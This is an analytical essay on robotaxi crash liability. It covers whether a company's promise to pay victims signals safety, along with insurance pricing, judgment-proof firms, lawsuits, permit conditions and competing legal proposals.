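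A promise is also a weaker signal if many people never claim. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, written at the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled a market where only some buyers use their warranties. In the model, a company improves its product until

c′(q) = sW

Here c′(q) is the extra cost of a small improvement in quality, s is the share of customers who would claim, and W is the payment to each. If half the people a robotaxi company injures claim $100,000 each, the company has the same incentive to improve safety as if all of them claimed $50,000 each. Golding also found that companies have no incentive to minimise the trouble of claiming. A reader should therefore check how a victim would claim under the promise. A simple form and payment within a month add more to the safety claim than a larger sum that requires two years of arbitration.

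A company's willingness to accept liability may sometimes be a warning. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2018) considered letting manufacturers opt in to a compensation scheme that would replace most lawsuits. They decided against it for now because a manufacturer facing many lawsuits over one design might join to save money instead of fixing the design. This is a reason to ask what a company gets in return for accepting liability.

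### Whether paying makes the cars safer

Abraham and Rabin think manufacturers should pay for crashes because manufacturers design the driving system and can compare the cost of a safety feature with the cost of the crashes it would prevent. A manufacturer that pays even for crashes nobody can yet prevent also has a reason to research how to prevent them. Under negligence law it has less reason to do so, because it owes nothing if it took reasonable care.

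This incentive grows with mileage. In the example, the worse company could save 30 cents a mile, before any punitive damages, by making its cars as safe as its rival's. At 100 million miles a year, it would save $30 million, enough to pay for a large engineering team, but at 2 million miles it would save only $600,000. The direct incentive is therefore weakest just after launch, when the system is least proven, although a company that plans to grow will also consider its later costs.

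The legal economist Steven Shavell argues that making manufacturers pay would not reduce risk. His *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) models a future in which every vehicle drives itself and every crash involves two vehicles. Suppose travellers A and B each lose $25,000 in a crash. With no liability, A bears his own $25,000 loss. If manufacturers are liable, A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and recovers it from A through charges per mile, while B's manufacturer covers A's loss. A is still $25,000 worse off, so he has no more reason to choose a safer car or travel less than he would without liability.

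Shavell's solution is for manufacturers to pay damages to the state. A would then bear his own loss and the charge, which together equal the full harm of $50,000. But the payment wouldn't compensate anyone, so travellers would need their own insurance.

This warning is useful for a world full of robotaxis, but it matters less today. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, she suffers nearly all the harm, and without liability the rider and the company would bear little of it. Shavell's result also assumes that travellers choose safer vehicles to avoid losses. If they can't tell which robotaxi is safer, the manufacturer may have little reason to spend money on safety unless it has to pay for crashes.

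### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than its assets are worth. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of releasing a software fault that causes $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. It would lose money by spending $1 million a year to remove the danger, even though this would prevent $5 million a year in expected harm to the public.

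Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A poor company's promise is a weak signal as well as a weak incentive, because the company can promise $500 million knowing it will never pay. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care avoids liability altogether and so saves more.

A wealthy group can create the same problem by running its robotaxis through a subsidiary with few assets. A reader should check which company signed the promise and whether the parent has guaranteed it.

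Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules may improve decisions about safety but may also keep out some poorer companies that ought to operate. The $5 million of insurance that some American states require would cover 1% of the harm in this example.

### Insurers' prices as evidence

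An insurer that has to pay for crashes has a good reason to find out how likely they are. If it also charges dangerous companies more, its price could be evidence of safety, because the insurer loses money if it is wrong. A safety assessor who earns a fixed fee doesn't bear that risk.

This works only if the insurer can tell safe companies from dangerous ones. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, but weakens them when they cannot. In the example, an insurer that can't tell the two companies apart might charge both 30 cents a mile, halfway between their expected payments for deaths and injuries. Accepting liability would then cost both companies the same, so it wouldn't show which one is safer or reward it for being safer.

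Injury claims give an insurer some information fairly soon. Over 2 million miles, the safer company should have about two injury crashes and the worse one about six. If the insurer treats three or fewer as the mark of a safe company, it will misjudge each company about one time in seven. For deaths, the expected numbers are 0.02 and 0.06, so the claims history would be almost useless and the insurer would have to examine the engineering, much as a reviewer of the safety case does.

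The public rarely sees the terms on which robotaxi fleets are insured. Changing Lanes reports that the market is thin and dominated by specialist insurers, and that the largest fleets' arrangements are not public. Big companies can also carry much of the risk themselves. The Swiss Re studies of Waymo's claims are published research, not an insurer's agreement to carry the risk at a given price.

A premium can also be low for reasons unrelated to safe driving. If the company's terms limit what riders can claim, or the company has agreed to repay the insurer, the insurer can charge less for the same cars. Before relying on a premium, a reader would need to know the price per mile, the most the insurer will pay, and how much of each claim the company pays itself. Abraham and Rabin suggest showing buyers a vehicle's safety record and its past charges for crash compensation, much as sellers disclose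 fuel economy. That would be more useful than a private insurance quote, because anyone could use it to compare vehicles.

### What lawsuits reveal and what they discourage

A lawsuit can reveal evidence that a company would never publish, as happened with Tesla's crash data in the Benavides case. A victim's lawyer might obtain a safety case and find that managers knew of a danger and accepted it.

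This could discourage companies from writing such things down. Marchant and Bazzi describe a 1999 case in which a California jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, including $4.8 billion in punitive damages, after a drunk driver rear-ended one of its cars and the people inside suffered severe burns. The company had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. Jurors saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer weighed the costs and benefits of such improvements, although there was no evidence that GM had ever used it in a decision.

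Experiments suggest that this reaction is common. Mock jurors in a study by the economist Kip Viscusi were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded more, when a company had compared costs and benefits before making a safety decision. They awarded still more when the company had put a higher value on human life, although a higher value would lead it to make safer choices.

A lawyer could use the risks accepted in a safety case in the same way, which gives the company a reason to leave doubts out or not to look for them. The company might also publish less, since a framework with the thresholds filled in shows an opponent what to ask for.

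But staying ignorant has legal risks too. Marchant and Bazzi cite an analysis of punitive awards that found three common causes: failing to gather enough safety information, failing to fix a known danger, and knowingly misleading the public. They consider concealment perhaps the greatest risk. A company that records a danger, fixes it and explains the decision is therefore probably in a better position than one that never looked. The worst position, rightly, is to record a serious danger and do nothing.

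Lawsuits may also discourage exaggerated safety claims. Researchers have found that people react especially strongly when a product meant to protect them causes harm, a response known as betrayal aversion. Marchant and Bazzi warn that companies that hint their cars will never crash could face angrier juries after a crash. If this made companies more cautious in their advertising, the public would lose little.

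Most of this evidence comes from mock juries and older products. Waymo faces ordinary American liability and still publishes far more than its competitors, so fear of lawsuits doesn't stop every company from being open. That fear may still explain why the thresholds and accepted risks stay private.

Settlements limit how much evidence comes out. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's relatives on undisclosed terms within two weeks of her death. General Motors also settled on undisclosed terms with the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson, even though the police report had blamed him alone. A payment therefore doesn't show that the car was at fault, and a quick settlement may prevent anyone from finding out whether it was.

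A generous promise would make this problem worse. If the company pays everyone its cars hurt, victims don't need to prove a defect, and their lawyers have no reason to ask for the safety case. That is good for victims, but engineers and regulators learn less from the crashes. A regulator could make up for this by requiring the company to report every claim it pays, with the cause of the crash and the software version.

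### Making liability a condition of a permit

Changing Lanes proposes requiring companies to accept all liability as a condition of their permits. It argues that regulators may lack the skill to judge the engineering, but can easily notice when a company won't accept liability for its product. The condition would also stop a company from making a public promise and then withdrawing most of it in its contracts. In the newsletter's view, Texas could adopt the condition by rule, without new legislation.

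The condition would probably help victims more than it would help anyone judging a safety claim. Once every permitted company has accepted liability, you can't use acceptance to tell which of them is safest. The condition would keep out only companies that refused it, and in the example a company with cars three times as dangerous would still find it worthwhile to accept.

The state would also have to define "all liability". It could require the company to pay for every crash involving its cars, including one in which a speeding motorist hits a stopped robotaxi, or only for crashes where a human driver would have had to pay. The first rule would be simpler, but the company's payments would partly reflect how badly other people drive. The second would match payments more closely to the system's own mistakes but lead to more disputes about fault.

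Changing Lanes cites proposals by Abraham and Rabin and by another law professor, Mark Geistfeld, in support, but neither is a permit condition. Abraham and Rabin want a federal law that would override state rules and take effect once 25% of registered vehicles are Level 4 or 5. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensates people for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, without proof of a defect. The fund would cover medical bills, lost wages and set amounts for serious pain, but not property damage. Victims would give up most lawsuits against manufacturers, though they could still seek punitive damages where state law allows.

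Geistfeld's 2017 proposal takes nearly the opposite approach. A manufacturer would escape liability for its system's design if testing before sale showed that the vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and if it warned buyers about the remaining risk. Strong evidence would therefore reduce what the company owed, and a company that didn't have to pay for a crash might have an unusually good safety case.

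Abraham and Rabin consider "twice as safe" too easy a test, because courts don't excuse a product for being better than an obsolete one. They point out that a chainsaw guard can be badly designed even if it makes the saw twice as safe as one with no guard. The test is also impractical when applied to deaths, because no company can drive enough miles before launch to show that it has passed.

A permit condition wouldn't replace other safety rules. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability and regulation by who knows more about the danger, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each approach costs to run. Liability is favoured because robotaxi companies know their software better than any regulator, and their cars record crashes and are easy to identify. Regulation is favoured because a small company may be unable to pay for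 a disaster, and many victims won't sue over minor injuries. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either.

### Objections to making companies pay more

The most serious objection is that liability could delay cars that would save lives. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, explain that even if self-driving cars reduce crashes overall, they shift the cost of the remaining ones from drivers to manufacturers. After any crash, an expert can usually suggest a small change that would have prevented it. That change looks cheap compared with a death, even if nobody had thought of it before the crash.

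A good overall safety record may not help much in court. General Motors once argued that its pickup trucks were safer overall than most vehicles, even if the fuel tank's position slightly increased the risk of fire in side impacts. Juries largely rejected the argument, and a robotaxi company could face the same difficulty. Marchant and Lindor suggest that lawmakers might protect manufacturers from liability, as Congress did for makers of childhood vaccines, but they acknowledge that this would reduce the incentive to keep improving.

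Changing Lanes replies that people similarly predicted in 1993 that features like adaptive cruise control couldn't be insured without legal limits on liability. Carmakers went on to sell them widely. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* accepts that the concerns are real, but expects the legal system to resolve them without delaying the technology. Waymo's growth to 271 million driverless miles also suggests that ordinary liability doesn't stop a well-funded company.

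The cost of liability could stop a small company. Suppose a new company is as safe as the safer company in the example and drives 2 million miles a year. Its crashes should cost about $300,000 a year. An insurer with no record of its driving might treat it like the less safe company and charge $900,000, leaving it $100,000 a year for everything else, including research. The market would lose a safe competitor because nobody could yet tell that it was safe.

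Changing Lanes argues that small companies would prefer a predictable duty to pay over the risk of an enormous verdict. That is plausible, but a jury could still add punitive damages even if a company had accepted liability in its permit. To make the cost predictable, lawmakers would have to limit those damages in return, and victims would lose one of the few penalties large enough to make the worse company in the example unprofitable.

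A stricter rule for robotaxis could also favour human drivers, many of whom carry too little insurance to pay for a serious injury. If robotaxi fares include the full cost of crashes and human drivers avoid part of theirs, some passengers will choose the more dangerous ride because it is cheaper. The fairest solution would be to require human drivers to carry more insurance too.

Lawyers are also expensive. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study in which injured people received only 52% of the money spent on car accident cases. Another study, from 1991, estimated that running a true no-fault system would take about seven cents of every dollar. The expense is a good reason not to require proof of a defect in every crash, but it is a weak argument against making companies pay, because a promise to pay without that proof would avoid most of it.

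People who argue about liability rules often have a stake in them. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) supports strict liability as a way to give victims access to justice, and the association represents trial lawyers, who earn fees from injury claims. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. A financial interest is a reason to check an argument but doesn't refute it, whether the argument comes from a trial lawyer or from a robotaxi company asking for protection from liability.

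Keiichi Ito makes a very different proposal, which would move the duty to pay away from companies. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026), he argues that society accepts the risks of motor traffic for its own benefit but has made individual drivers bear nearly all the blame for accidents. Once no driver is making decisions, he would have the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology take over liability, with money from manufacturers, in a system modeled on compensation for nuclear accidents.

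This proposal could compensate victims reliably, and an authority that might have to pay would have a strong reason to read the safety case. But the authority might also refuse good systems to protect itself, or hesitate to admit that it had approved a bad one. Manufacturers' incentive to improve safety would depend on how the authority set their contributions. If every company paid the same amount per mile, a company with dangerous vehicles wouldn't reduce its contribution by making them safer. The proposal also fits poorly with American federal law, because NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale.

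### Whether a safety claim without liability is worthless

Crash data can be true no matter who pays for the crashes. If Waymo refused all liability tomorrow, its past crashes and miles would stay the same. This is the simplest objection to some people's view, which goes further than Changing Lanes, that a safety claim is worthless unless the company accepts liability.

Accepting liability doesn't make a claim true, because a rich company can afford to be wrong. Over 100 million miles, the worse company in the example would pay $45 million for deaths and injuries, and the safer one $15 million. The extra $30 million won't deter a parent company willing to lose billions to enter a market. Changing Lanes puts Cruise's operating losses at more than $10 billion over eight years, several hundred times its fines and reported settlement after the dragging in San Francisco.

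Managers can also be sincerely mistaken, as the people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft were when they believed it was safe. A promise to accept liability shows at most that managers expect few crashes.

An example with assumed numbers shows how much weight accepted liability might deserve. Suppose half of all companies have good systems, and 80% of those companies accept liability, compared with 40% of companies with bad systems. Some companies with good systems refuse because their lawyers are cautious, while some with bad systems accept because they have plenty of money. The last column adds 50 million driverless miles without a death, using the death rates from the earlier example of a good and a bad system.

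| What the company does | Chance that its system is good | The same chance after 50 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts liability | 67% | 95% |
| Refuses liability | 25% | 76% |

A company's refusal to accept liability should make a reader considerably more doubtful of its safety claim. But a company that refuses and has a clean record is still more likely to be safe than one that accepts and has no record. Refusal would make the claim worthless only if companies with safe cars always accepted liability, which is unlikely while lawyers, insurers and uncertain laws also influence the decision.

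A company's refusal to accept liability matters more when nobody can check its safety claim. If the company reports "zero notable incidents" without defining "notable", a reader has almost no other evidence to judge the claim by. Grossman's reasoning also applies to the missing information. The company could easily have published the definition and the data, so it is fair to assume that they would not have helped its case.

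Accepted liability can also cover future driving, so a company that has promised to pay still has a reason to be careful after a major update or a move to a new city, when much of its record of past crashes loses its value. A new company with few assets has neither a record nor a credible promise. It could get a wealthy parent company to guarantee its payments, or buy insurance from a firm that has examined its safety case. It could also start with so few cars that it can afford to pay for the harm they might do.
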